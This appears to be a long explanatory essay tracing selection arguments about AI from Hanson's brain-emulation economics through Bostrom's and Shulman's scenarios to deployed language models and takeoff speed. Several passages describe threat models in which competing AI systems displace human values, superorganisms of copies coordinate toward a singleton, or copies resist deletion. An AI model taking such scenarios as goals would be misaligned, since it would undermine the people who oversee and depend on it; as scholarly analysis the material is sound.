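# From brain emulations to deployed language models: how the argument that selection will shape AI changed

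## Selection, brain emulations and language models: the background

Selection arguments about artificial intelligence concern populations of AI systems rather than a single system. People or programs copy the systems, the copies differ from one another, and some kinds are copied more than others. Over time, the traits that help a system spread become common, whether or not people value them. Most writers who make the argument conclude that competition will favour systems that spread well over systems that serve human ends.

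Writers who argue that selection will shape AI have applied the argument to two very different kinds of system. From the 1990s to the 2010s, most of them pictured brain emulations, which are software reproductions of particular human brains, competing for work in an economy that grew very rapidly. Since 2023, most have pictured commercial language models, which rival companies train and run for paying customers. Both versions take their logic from evolutionary biology, but they differ in their substrate, the kind of system that undergoes selection. A change of substrate can alter the argument's premises without anyone saying so.

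### Three conditions and a sum

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of what natural selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction, or differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also proposes his own formulations. Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985 and called them jointly necessary and sufficient. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes that passage and reads it as a conditional, meaning that if all three conditions hold,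 the population changes. Anyone making a selection argument about AI has to show separately whether the conditions hold for some population of AI systems, and how strongly.

None of the three conditions requires genes, cells or purposes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well through cultural inheritance as through Mendelian inheritance. He also described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube, with an enzyme and raw materials but no living cell. When the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The molecules had no purposes, and the mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. Fitness, the rate at which a variant's copies increase relative to those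 of its rivals, therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the variant. The conditions can also be met intentionally, as when a farmer breeds only from the best milkers.

How fast selection works is a matter of arithmetic. Take a variant that makes up 1% of a population and grows 10% faster than its rival in each copying cycle. At the start there is one copy of the variant for every 99 of the rival. Each cycle multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so the variant draws level after n cycles, where

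1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

An observer would notice little for the first half of that time, because the variant has only 9% of the population after 24 cycles. It has 99% after 96 cycles.

A cycle here means the time it takes for success to lead to more copies. With weekly cycles, the variant passes half the population in under a year. With three-month cycles, the same takeover lasts about twelve years, which gives people much more time to notice and object. The size of the advantage matters about as much. At 1% per cycle instead of 10%, the variant needs roughly 460 cycles instead of 48. Starting rarity matters far less. A variant that starts at one in ten thousand needs about 97 cycles, only twice as many as one that starts at one in a hundred.

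The calculation assumes a constant advantage, no intervention, enough copies of the variant that bad luck cannot wipe it out early, and that every copy inherits the trait. If one copy in eleven loses the trait, the whole 10% advantage disappears, so unreliable copying can stop selection even if nobody intends it to. The calculation also covers only shares of the population, not absolute numbers. Lewontin stressed that natural selection can occur without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria divide at different rates in more broth than they can eat. The slower strain keeps multiplying while its share falls towards zero. Its numbers will fall only if some resource runs short.

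### What a brain emulation would be

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the standard technical account of brain emulation, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. The basic idea is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

Emulating a brain requires three capabilities. Technicians must first preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software must then trace every cell through the stack of images, identify its type and connections, and estimate how it responds to input. Finally, a computer must run the model, together with a simulated body and possibly a simulated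 environment. Because the model is data, anyone with the file and enough hardware can start a second one with the same memories and skills.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on the hypothesis that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If so, people could copy workers that nobody would know how to design. Sandberg and Bostrom also grade success by levels, from a parts list up to an emulation recognisable as a particular individual and, beyond that, one able to perform all the tasks of a normal human job. Selection arguments about emulations depend on reaching this last level. An emulation that reached it might or might not be conscious, and an employer could be indifferent to whether it was.

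*Everything and More*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, doubts that a map of the brain's wiring would be enough to reproduce a mind. If neurochemistry matters as well, an emulation would have to capture more detail, and how to build one becomes much less clear. Sandberg and Bostrom had already allowed for this. They assumed that at some scale between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops making a functional difference, and conceded that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

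The technology is still at the stage of the fruit fly. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research institute, with collaborators, published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. An earlier map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, had already served as the basis for a working model. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in it identical electrical properties and fitted a single free number, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, credit this very crude model with 91% accuracy across 164 experimental predictions. (Shiu is a co-author of the report, and the predictions mostly concern feeding and grooming.)

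In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected a complete fly-brain emulation to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model drew on Shiu's published work and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. That autumn, after the male fly's wiring map prompted a wave of hobbyist demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections link two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess or fit those values.

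Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and puts the budget threshold for a complete human wiring map at $100 billion. Among older forecasts, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives "very roughly mid-century",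 and Sandberg in 2014 gave even odds of success by 2064. Arguments based on human brain emulations are therefore about something that does not yet exist.

### What a deployed language model is

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model as an example of something that is not an emulation. A model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because it has learned the patterns in the text but not the causal structure of the brain that produced it.

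A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The trained weights are a file, as an emulation would be, and a firm that deploys the model loads this file onto many machines to serve many customers at once. Each running copy is called an instance. Instances of one model share the same weights, so they differ only in the text they are processing and in the randomness with which they pick words.

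With an emulation the unit of copying is fairly obvious. With a deployed model there are several candidates, and they behave differently.

Instances are the most numerous, because a new one can start whenever a customer opens a conversation. Most leave nothing behind when they end. If a model runs in twice as many instances this month as last, its weights have in effect doubled in number, and customers have selected them by choosing to use the model.

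A system prompt is a block of instructions that the business using a model places ahead of the user's messages, for example telling it to act as a travel agent. Anyone can copy a prompt and change a sentence, and the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) relied on this. Twenty agents running on the same unchanged model answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. The program removed any agent that went bankrupt and gave its replacement a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so their own planning could not have produced any adaptation. A comparison group kept the copying and rewording but lost members at random, which removes differential reproduction but keeps Lewontin's other two conditions.

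The design also shows why it helps to separate two roles that people often treat as one when they talk about "an AI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which pass on their structure in copies, from interactors, which interact with the environment as wholes and thereby affect which replicators spread. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the whole agent (prompt and weights together) prospered or went bankrupt, but only the prompt had descendants.

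Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The resulting model starts from the original's weights and keeps most of its behaviour, so a model whose weights are public can have many modified descendants. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another. The new model may differ in size and design and inherit none of the original's weights, but still pick up its manner and some of its habits. The resemblance is looser than in a direct copy, and the calculation above showed how quickly loose inheritance can erode an advantage.

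A model's traits can also pass to its successors. When a company replaces a model, its engineers carry over data, code and training methods, and they may train the new model partly on the old one's outputs or on users' reactions to it. A trait that sold well can therefore persist even if none of the old model's weights are reused. The lineage (the line of copies and modified successors) then continues through the company's working methods as much as through any file.

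These candidates also change at different speeds. An operator can revise a prompt in an afternoon, while a successor model usually takes months to produce, and the example above depended on that difference.

### Terms and questions

Three terms from the older literature recur in both versions. "Singleton" is Bostrom's name for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can overrule the rest. A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability, whether in one system or across the economy.

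A fair comparison puts the same questions to each version:

1. What multiplies? A whole mind, a file of weights, a paragraph of instructions and a company's way of training models vary in different ways and copy with different accuracy.
2. Who decides on copying? Humans may set the criteria and control which systems multiply (the breeder scenario), or systems may spread in an open environment without such control (the ecosystem scenario).
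3. What is scarce? Computing power, wages, customers and electricity are all possibilities, and the answer settles whether the slower variant merely becomes rare or disappears.
4. Which traits win? "Whatever spreads" is true by definition. An argument has content only if it names traits, such as diligence, deceit or cheapness, and explains why they would lead to more copies.
5. Who loses? It could be human workers, human owners, the public at large, or the AI systems themselves.
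6. How fast does it go? That depends on the length of a cycle and the size of the advantage, and few writers state either.
7. Who could stop it? A singleton could, by hypothesis. Where there is none, the candidates are governments, the firms that hold the weights, and customers, each with some power over copying and some reason not to use it.

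## The argument from copyable brain emulations, 1994 to 2016

The argument about emulations began as labour economics. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages if anyone could copy a trained worker like a file. Hanson, who later became an economics professor, had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind from scratch would be harder than copying one. He therefore assumed that emulations would come first, and that scientists would still know too little about the brain to redesign it. His emulations are people with human skills and motives in unusual circumstances, and the economy still runs largely on what such people can do.

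All of this literature rests on assumptions of that kind. Writers had no emulations to observe, so they reasoned from economics and evolutionary theory about what would follow if emulations existed. Readers can test the conclusions only by checking the steps and varying the premises. In an interview in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch reminded Hanson that Hanson had put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

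### How copying drives wages down

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her memories and skills but none of her possessions, and it would have to find its own job. She has no strong feelings about having a copy around, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even start out in debt for its own hardware and pay it off.

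The same reasoning holds for the second copy and the thousandth. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and she keeps agreeing to more until the wage reaches her minimum. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to copy themselves, the wage falls to about the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept, provided that those who agree are too numerous to form a cartel. The profession is then larger than ever, but much of it consists of copies of one lawyer, and other lawyers have lost their jobs.

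A made-up example shows how small differences in productivity come to matter. Suppose that hardware, power and cooling for one emulation cost $10 a day, and that workers will accept a wage that just covers this. Two emulations, Anna and Ben, draft 10 and 11 contracts a day. While a contract sells for $20, Anna earns $200 a day and Ben $220, so investors will finance copies of either. The copies push the price down. At $1 a contract, a copy of Anna only breaks even, but a copy of Ben still makes a profit of $1 a day, so investors keep copying Ben. The price falls towards about 91 cents, where Ben's copies break even. At that price, each copy of Anna earns about $9.09 a day, which doesn't cover the $10 it costs to run.

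Anna is as good a lawyer as she ever was. At $20 a contract, the 10% gap cost her a little income, but at 91 cents no copy of her can pay to run. Leisure has the same effect as slowness. If Anna works at Ben's speed but stops an hour early in an eleven-hour day, she produces 10 contracts to his 11 and cannot cover her rent unless the free hour improves the rest of her work enough to make up the difference. Because hardware is scarce, an emulation that cannot pay its rent stops running, whereas Lewontin's slower bacteria could keep multiplying in ample broth even as their share shrank.

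Hanson's forecast is a little looser than this limiting case. In *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation), Hanson (2016) expected almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of hardware costs. He thought this would happen once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. Most wages would then go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, people about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions or heads of state. He had also allowed for exceptions in 1994, noting that a large family of copies may think too much alike for creative trades and that labour markets need time to absorb new workers.

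### The growth model

Wages can fall in one trade while the rest of the economy carries on as before. To see what happens when copyable workers can do every job, Hanson built a formal growth model, which he announced in 1998 and set out in a longer paper. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a standard production equation,

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, K ordinary capital and M ordinary computers. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. His one unusual step was to let labour be the sum of human workers and machine workers who can replace them.

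In Hanson's model, nobody builds machine workers while they cost too much, and human wages rise with output per head. As computers get cheaper, a machine worker eventually earns as good a return as any other computer. Investors then build enough machine workers to keep the two returns equal, and from that point the wage follows the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, so the wage does too.

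Steady growth in the model comes to

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson set a at 1% a year, h at 1.5% and p at about 35%, which corresponds to halving every two years. Before machine workers arrive, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. Afterwards labour is in effect a kind of computer, so its weight of 0.25 moves from α to γ:

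Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 ≈ 0.043

After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 ≈ 0.45

Output now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The top of the fraction grows because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom shrinks because the economy can now reinvest its output in more labour, which it could not do when all workers were human. On the same figures, the number of workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so each worker has less to consume. Economists call this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population able to outgrow its economy ends up near subsistence.

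The prediction of fast growth depends less on the model's assumptions than the prediction that human wages collapse. Suppose, plausibly, that customers insist on human beings for some services, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05. Output still doubles every 27 months, but human wages rise with it. People who own a steady share of capital get rich in either case. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a later treatment that does without emulations, emphasises scarce land and energy instead. It argues that technical progress may hold wages up for a while, but that this scarcity makes it highly plausible that human wages eventually fall below subsistence.

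The pace is the weakest number. Hanson called 18 months conservative and supported it by extrapolating from economic history. The median estimate had the world economy moving to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, but 2025 has passed without that change. In 2016 Hanson expected an emulation economy to double every few weeks, based on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass and how much growth sped up in earlier economic eras.

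Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan criticized the book sharply but accepted its central step. Writing for Econlib (2016), he granted the book's premise about the technology but complained that the reasoning from it was not very rigorous. In another Econlib piece, he called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but said that it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software.

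### From cheap labour to changed values

Competition also selects workers by what they want, not only by how much they produce. Suppose Ben will not live on less than $20 a day, while Anna is slower but will live on $15. Copies of Anna can then take the whole market by charging $1.50 a contract, because Ben would earn only $16.50 a day at that price and would refuse the work.

Hanson expected the values of the emulation population to change quickly. He thought that few living people who would make productive emulations would accept a subsistence wage. If values stayed the same, that reluctance would stop the population explosion while wages were still well above subsistence. But a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's, so the most common values would soon be those of a few early emulations, the capable people who would work for the least and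 who valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed up this change. They would want borrowers who would repay, so they would look for people with extreme or pliable values and finance copies of them, rather than wait for blind variation to produce them.

Hanson argued that selection favours whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term financial return, so the winners are not simply the poorest or the most prolific emulations. Those too reluctant to copy themselves lose ground. Those who copy for pleasure also lose ground in the long run, because they spend wealth that would have bought more copies later. Leisure survives if it improves work enough to cover its cost, while other "frills" disappear. Much of the wish to raise children also disappears, because training an infant costs more than copying an adult.

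Attitudes to death would change as well. A copy might be made for a venture that would pay very well if it succeeded but would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its hardware. Some people would see the copy's end as a death and refuse the venture. Others would see it as no worse than waking after a drunken party with no memory of it, because an earlier version of them would carry on. The second group could take gambles that the first refused, and Hanson expected it to spread.

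He had to explain why selection has not already done this to humans, who in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. His explanation was that human generations are long. The prosperity of the last few centuries covers only about a dozen of them, and economic growth has outpaced the birth rate. Given enough time, small groups with very large families might come to dominate. His example was the Hutterites, an American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. Copying shortens a generation from decades to the time a factory takes to build hardware.

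Hanson did not regard this as a disaster. He expected total wealth to rise, and people who had invested their savings in shares or land could stop working and still grow richer. He advised governments to tax copies and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology, since a ban would only move it abroad. The emulations would mostly think their lives worth living, or they would not have agreed to be copied. In the 2016 book they also stay recognisably human, because Hanson thought brains were too complex to reorganise beyond a limited set of small adjustments. They might care less for art, sex or parenting, but they would keep the main human capacities.

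### Bostrom's two bad endings

Nick Bostrom drew on Hanson's economics but dropped the assumption that minds stay whole. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing ever more complex and worthwhile beings because it has done so until now. He argued that the past record is poor evidence for this, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers would find themselves on one of the few where it survived, looking back on a long history of success. Even if past progress was no accident, the conditions that produced it may not last. He offered two scenarios to weaken confidence in the default course, and said he was not predicting either.

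In Bostrom's first scenario, engineers learn to separate an emulation's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more. An emulation then has less and less reason to do its own thinking, because it can rent arithmetic from one supplier and language from another, and eventually hand its personal decisions to a service that reads its goals and manages its assets. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves become hobbyists and lose out to the others. The result may be an immensely capable economy of modules in which no component is conscious and nobody is left to benefit. The lack of consciousness troubled Bostrom, who saw no moral difference between a mind running on neurons and one running on silicon.

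The scenario works only if modules from different minds fit together. Bostrom admitted that they might not, because a mathematics module may work only with the language module it developed with. In that case, roughly human-sized minds would remain the efficient unit. But he argued that nobody has a good reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of biological tissue, which does not allow copying of parts or fast links between brains. He and Hanson therefore disagree about an engineering fact that no one can yet check.

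The second scenario, in which everybody stays conscious, requires only that the activities people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games and friendship, stop giving them a competitive advantage. These activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but fitness in a future economy might come from endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The most successful workers would then have few experiences worth having.

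Both scenarios look strange partly because present life is so comfortable. Bostrom attributed this comfort to an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which the tastes evolution gave us no longer fit our surroundings. For example, a man who wanted to maximise his offspring would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but hardly anyone does. Average income has risen because people have few children and children take a long time to grow up. But an emulation population could double in days, so no welfare scheme could guarantee it an income, however fast the economy grew. Even settling space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while unrestrained copying grows exponentially.

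Bostrom took seriously an objection from biology, that play and art might survive as advertisements for ability. Animals and people put a lot of resources into display, from the peacock's tail to poetry and parties, because signals that take a lot to produce are hard to fake. But he doubted that this was enough to rely on. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without them. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly can also verify its abilities more easily than through a display such as a song. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies he mentions, in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

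Bostrom called agents that keep both consciousness and interests beyond work "eudaemonic agents", and described two ways they could lose this competition. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or their numbers might hold steady while their share of population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. He doubted that they could defend their property for ever, but considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. But for someone who cares mainly about the people already living, secure property rights would remove most of the harm, which is close to Hanson's position.

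### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could help

Bostrom saw two ways to avoid a bad outcome. One is to stop unwanted variants from arising. Error-correcting codes can eliminate almost all copying mistakes, but emulations would also change as they learned, grew older, acquired new abilities, picked up ideas from each other and combined shared modules in untried ways. Preventing all of that would require a society without experimentation. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, so the starting population already contains the variant that spreads.

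The other way is to change what spreads. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, so that firms outsource only where the gain is greatest. Bostrom argued that a free market would not do this by itself, even if nearly everyone wanted conscious beings to survive. Their survival benefits everyone who cares about it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Property rights may also fail against much stronger rivals, and preferences may drift over long periods.

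The case for a singleton starts from the production a country gives up when it protects leisure and consciousness. Its neighbours need not adopt the same policy, so selection among countries replaces selection among emulations within the country. The protective country shrinks relative to its neighbours until it drops the policy or becomes insignificant. Its government may even foresee this and drop the policy early. Only a singleton, which by definition has no outside rivals, avoids this pressure. Bostrom counted many arrangements as singletons, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers, a superintelligent machine and a moral code so widely held that it enforces itself.

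How quickly a careful country would lose depends on how fast economies grow. If its policy slows its growth to 95% of its rival's rate, its size relative to the rival halves by the time the rival has doubled twenty times. If the rival grows 3% a year, that takes about 460 years, long enough for either government to change its policy many times. If the rival doubles every month, it takes twenty months. Bostrom noted that the "long run" could be short in a world of emulations, and without that speed his argument against local remedies is much weaker.

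Bostrom also described a case that counts against his conclusion. In a war over resources, coalitions would probably recruit wherever they could rather than divide into the efficient and the rest, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently and verifiably to a coalition. Some eudaemonic agents could then strike a good bargain with the eventual winners and stay safe, even though they were less efficient than their allies. He replied that a permanent winning alliance is a kind of singleton, and that war is a destructive and dangerous way to reach one.

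Hanson agreed with this diagnosis in his later book. He wrote that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the low-wage world, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He and Bostrom differed on whether such coordination would be worth having, though Bostrom ended by warning that a singleton might be oppressive and permanent, and that what to promote now is a separate question from what would work in the end.

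### Shulman's superorganisms

Bostrom's argument leaves open how rival powers would build a singleton. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests that competition itself could lead to one. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that selection would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims.

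People tire, so they do their best work for only a small part of the day, and they do none while asleep. An employer of emulations could save one while it is rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. The hardware could then run another fresh copy. Shulman estimated that this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would cooperate.

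Larger gains could come from experiments. A superorganism could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of schooling, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, most of which would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. It would reuse the failed copies' hardware for the next trial. These improvements would accumulate, unlike the one-time gain in output from the peak-state trick. The same methods could test copies for loyalty, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep that loyalty from drifting.

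Shulman did not think that willingness to be deleted would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. People who reject the survival view might still give their lives for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish emulation who is about to become two people, and cares equally about both, does best by making each care about the other.

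Owners add copies as long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, until wages equal the price of computing. At that point a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and self-concerned emulations can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. A government could forbid this, but a country that allowed it might gain overwhelming economic and military power within a few doublings. Other countries would then copy its rules or submit to them.

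Shulman also gave an example from war, in which each of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For self-concerned individuals, that is a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, it resembles an ordinary day's deletions, because it can replace the lost members once it has rebuilt the hardware. In 1994, however, Hanson had observed that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, since they lose only hardware. Self-concerned emulations would be nearly as willing to attack as a superorganism if they count restoration from a backup as survival and trust that the backups will outlast the retaliation.

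A ruler with access to billions of copies who share fixed values could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy that never drift from those values. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. They could also police treaties between states that distrust each other. Two such states might set up inspection teams with members from both lineages, let them search everywhere, and then return them to a saved state so that neither side learns the other's secrets. Enough of these treaties would together create a singleton and end competition.

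So superorganisms reduce the danger that worried Bostrom in 2004 but increase the danger of a single power with bad values. Which effect matters more depends on when the treaties are signed. If competition runs for long before then, the emulations that sign them may already have lost most of what humans value, and the single power will protect what is left. Shulman therefore advised choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care.

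### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He doubted that minds can share values easily. To him, Shulman seemed to picture values as a small file that a large mind can store anywhere with little effort. Hanson thought that the values of a large mind may be impossible to separate from everything else in it, and that parts which adapt to different circumstances will also drift apart in their values. He argued that history fits this view, since values are more unified in a single brain than across a large family or a species, and more unified in a team or a firm than across a nation.

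He also thought that Shulman's method would slow learning. If every copy returns to a single saved state, whatever each has learned on its task is lost, and there may be no way to merge a thousand specialists into one mind. The best all-round original may be mediocre at each job. He argued that evolution and culture have long been fitting human minds for loyal teams, so testing and shaping emulations for further loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

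Most of the gains would also be available through property, contracts and trade. Before it is copied, an emulation can agree to live on limited means and to end when the money runs out. Farmers have always lived with the risk of starving if their land yielded too little, and they did not need to be devoted to a collective to do so. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending those rights to relations within a lineage would take little extra effort.

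Hanson and Shulman are closer on short-lived copies than their exchange suggests. Both describe the same mechanism, but Hanson's relies on individual consent and Shulman's on collective loyalty. A copy that agrees in the morning to end that evening may change its mind as the end approaches, so the contract has to be enforceable, while members of Shulman's collectives need no enforcement. But Hanson had argued in 1994 that selection favours people who regard such an end as forgetting. By 2016 he had most emulation work done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it closes. He estimated that using spurs saves a factor of two or three but loses the chance to learn from the task.

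Hanson's historical evidence is weaker than it appears, because no family or firm could restore its members to an earlier state. His objection about learning is stronger. Resetting copies works only for jobs in which they learn nothing worth keeping, so the size of a superorganism's advantage depends on the share of such jobs, which neither author had a way to measure.

Hanson's other main objection was that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that they would span a civilisation. In a later addition, he conceded that workers who do the same range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensively trained original and would find it easier to agree on values. The objection about scale only partly answers Shulman's argument, because Shulman expected a singleton to form through treaties between superorganisms with different values,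 and those treaties require trustworthy inspection. Hanson also suspected that Shulman's paper was influenced by its host institute's belief in a single all-powerful mind. That belief is part of a dispute about sudden takeoff, which has its own literature.

### Multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose discussion of multipolar outcomes says much more about the emulations' own lives. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary, lists the main concerns. Copying would be so cheap that users would often start a copy and later turn it off, which in a sense kills a person. For some jobs, very short lives might be the most efficient. The workers might live much like slaves, and selection might produce workers who enjoy living that way. There could be so many of them that their welfare outweighs that of the relatively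 few humans.

It is hard to know whether the emulations would suffer. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the book, warned readers not to imagine themselves in an emulation's place. Most people would hate a life of constant work without their families, but their reaction is weak evidence of how minds that competition has selected for the work would feel. *Superintelligence 18* notes that employers would prefer people who enjoy working, and that injury and other familiar causes of misery would be absent. But it also notes that it is uncertain whether happiness makes anyone work harder, and if it does not, selection would not favor it.

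Scott Alexander, writing about the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, drew a harsher conclusion. He argued that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must eliminate everything that does not contribute directly to production, including love, family, art and hobbies. He thought that Bostrom, despite hedging, agreed and also feared that consciousness itself could be lost, while Hanson tended to see the same future as not necessarily so bad.

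Hanson and Alexander differ over how finely minds can be edited. Hanson expected emulations to be married and religious more often than people today, because such people are more productive. If marriage makes people steadier workers, it will survive competition as long as they can't get that steadiness without it. Once engineers can edit minds finely enough to separate the two, marriage no longer gives a competitive advantage. Alexander's "must" therefore holds for minds that can be edited this finely, but not for the emulations in Hanson's book. Hanson had written in 1994 that the era of emulations would end when people learned to modify brains substantially or to build human-level AI, and that it was hard to see past that point.

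### Emulations, or AI in general

None of these authors confined the argument to emulations. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, the short announcement of his growth model, wrote of "machine intelligence (uploads or AIs)". His equations apply to both, because they require only labour that investors can build and that gets cheaper as computers do. When Bostrom wrote in 2004 that emulations could reproduce almost instantly, he added artificial intelligences in brackets. Shulman switched to "software intelligences" when discussing rivalry between nations.

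Emulations mattered much more to the reasoning about values. Hanson's lawyer can refuse an offer, decide what makes a life worth living and dread being switched off. People differ in these respects, and selection acts on the differences. Anyone making a selection argument about an AI with no human original has to explain where its motives come from. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) discussed Bostrom's mindless outsourcers and also applied selection to AI systems built from scratch. He compared them to "Spiegelman's monsters", the RNA molecules that evolved in the test-tube experiments Lewontin described. He argued that systems with no duty to respect human life and property might outcompete systems that protect people, and then recycle human settlements for raw materials.

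## Takeoff speed, and arguments before 2022 that did without emulations

The arguments about emulations depended heavily on speed. Bostrom's careful country, for example, loses ground quickly only if its rivals grow quickly. Writers on AI usually discuss speed as "fast takeoff", a phrase that covers two events with opposite effects on selection.

In a local takeoff, one system improves so much faster than everything else that it becomes a singleton, and competition between AI systems ends. Selection may have shaped the winner until then, but afterwards the outcome depends on what the winner does. In a global takeoff, no system pulls far ahead, but the whole population of AI systems copies itself and changes very quickly. Competition continues, and many generations of copies can pass before legislators, courts or customers respond.

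A global takeoff can turn into a local one. Suppose that one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. How much better its systems are depends on how quickly AI improves:

lead = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the leader is six months ahead of its rival and performance on some measure doubles every year, the leader's systems are 2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4 times as good. If performance doubles every month, they are 64 times as good, and the rival can bring the ratio back to about 1.4 only by cutting its lag to two weeks. Whether a general speed-up produces a single winner therefore depends on how easily rivals can copy each other's improvements.

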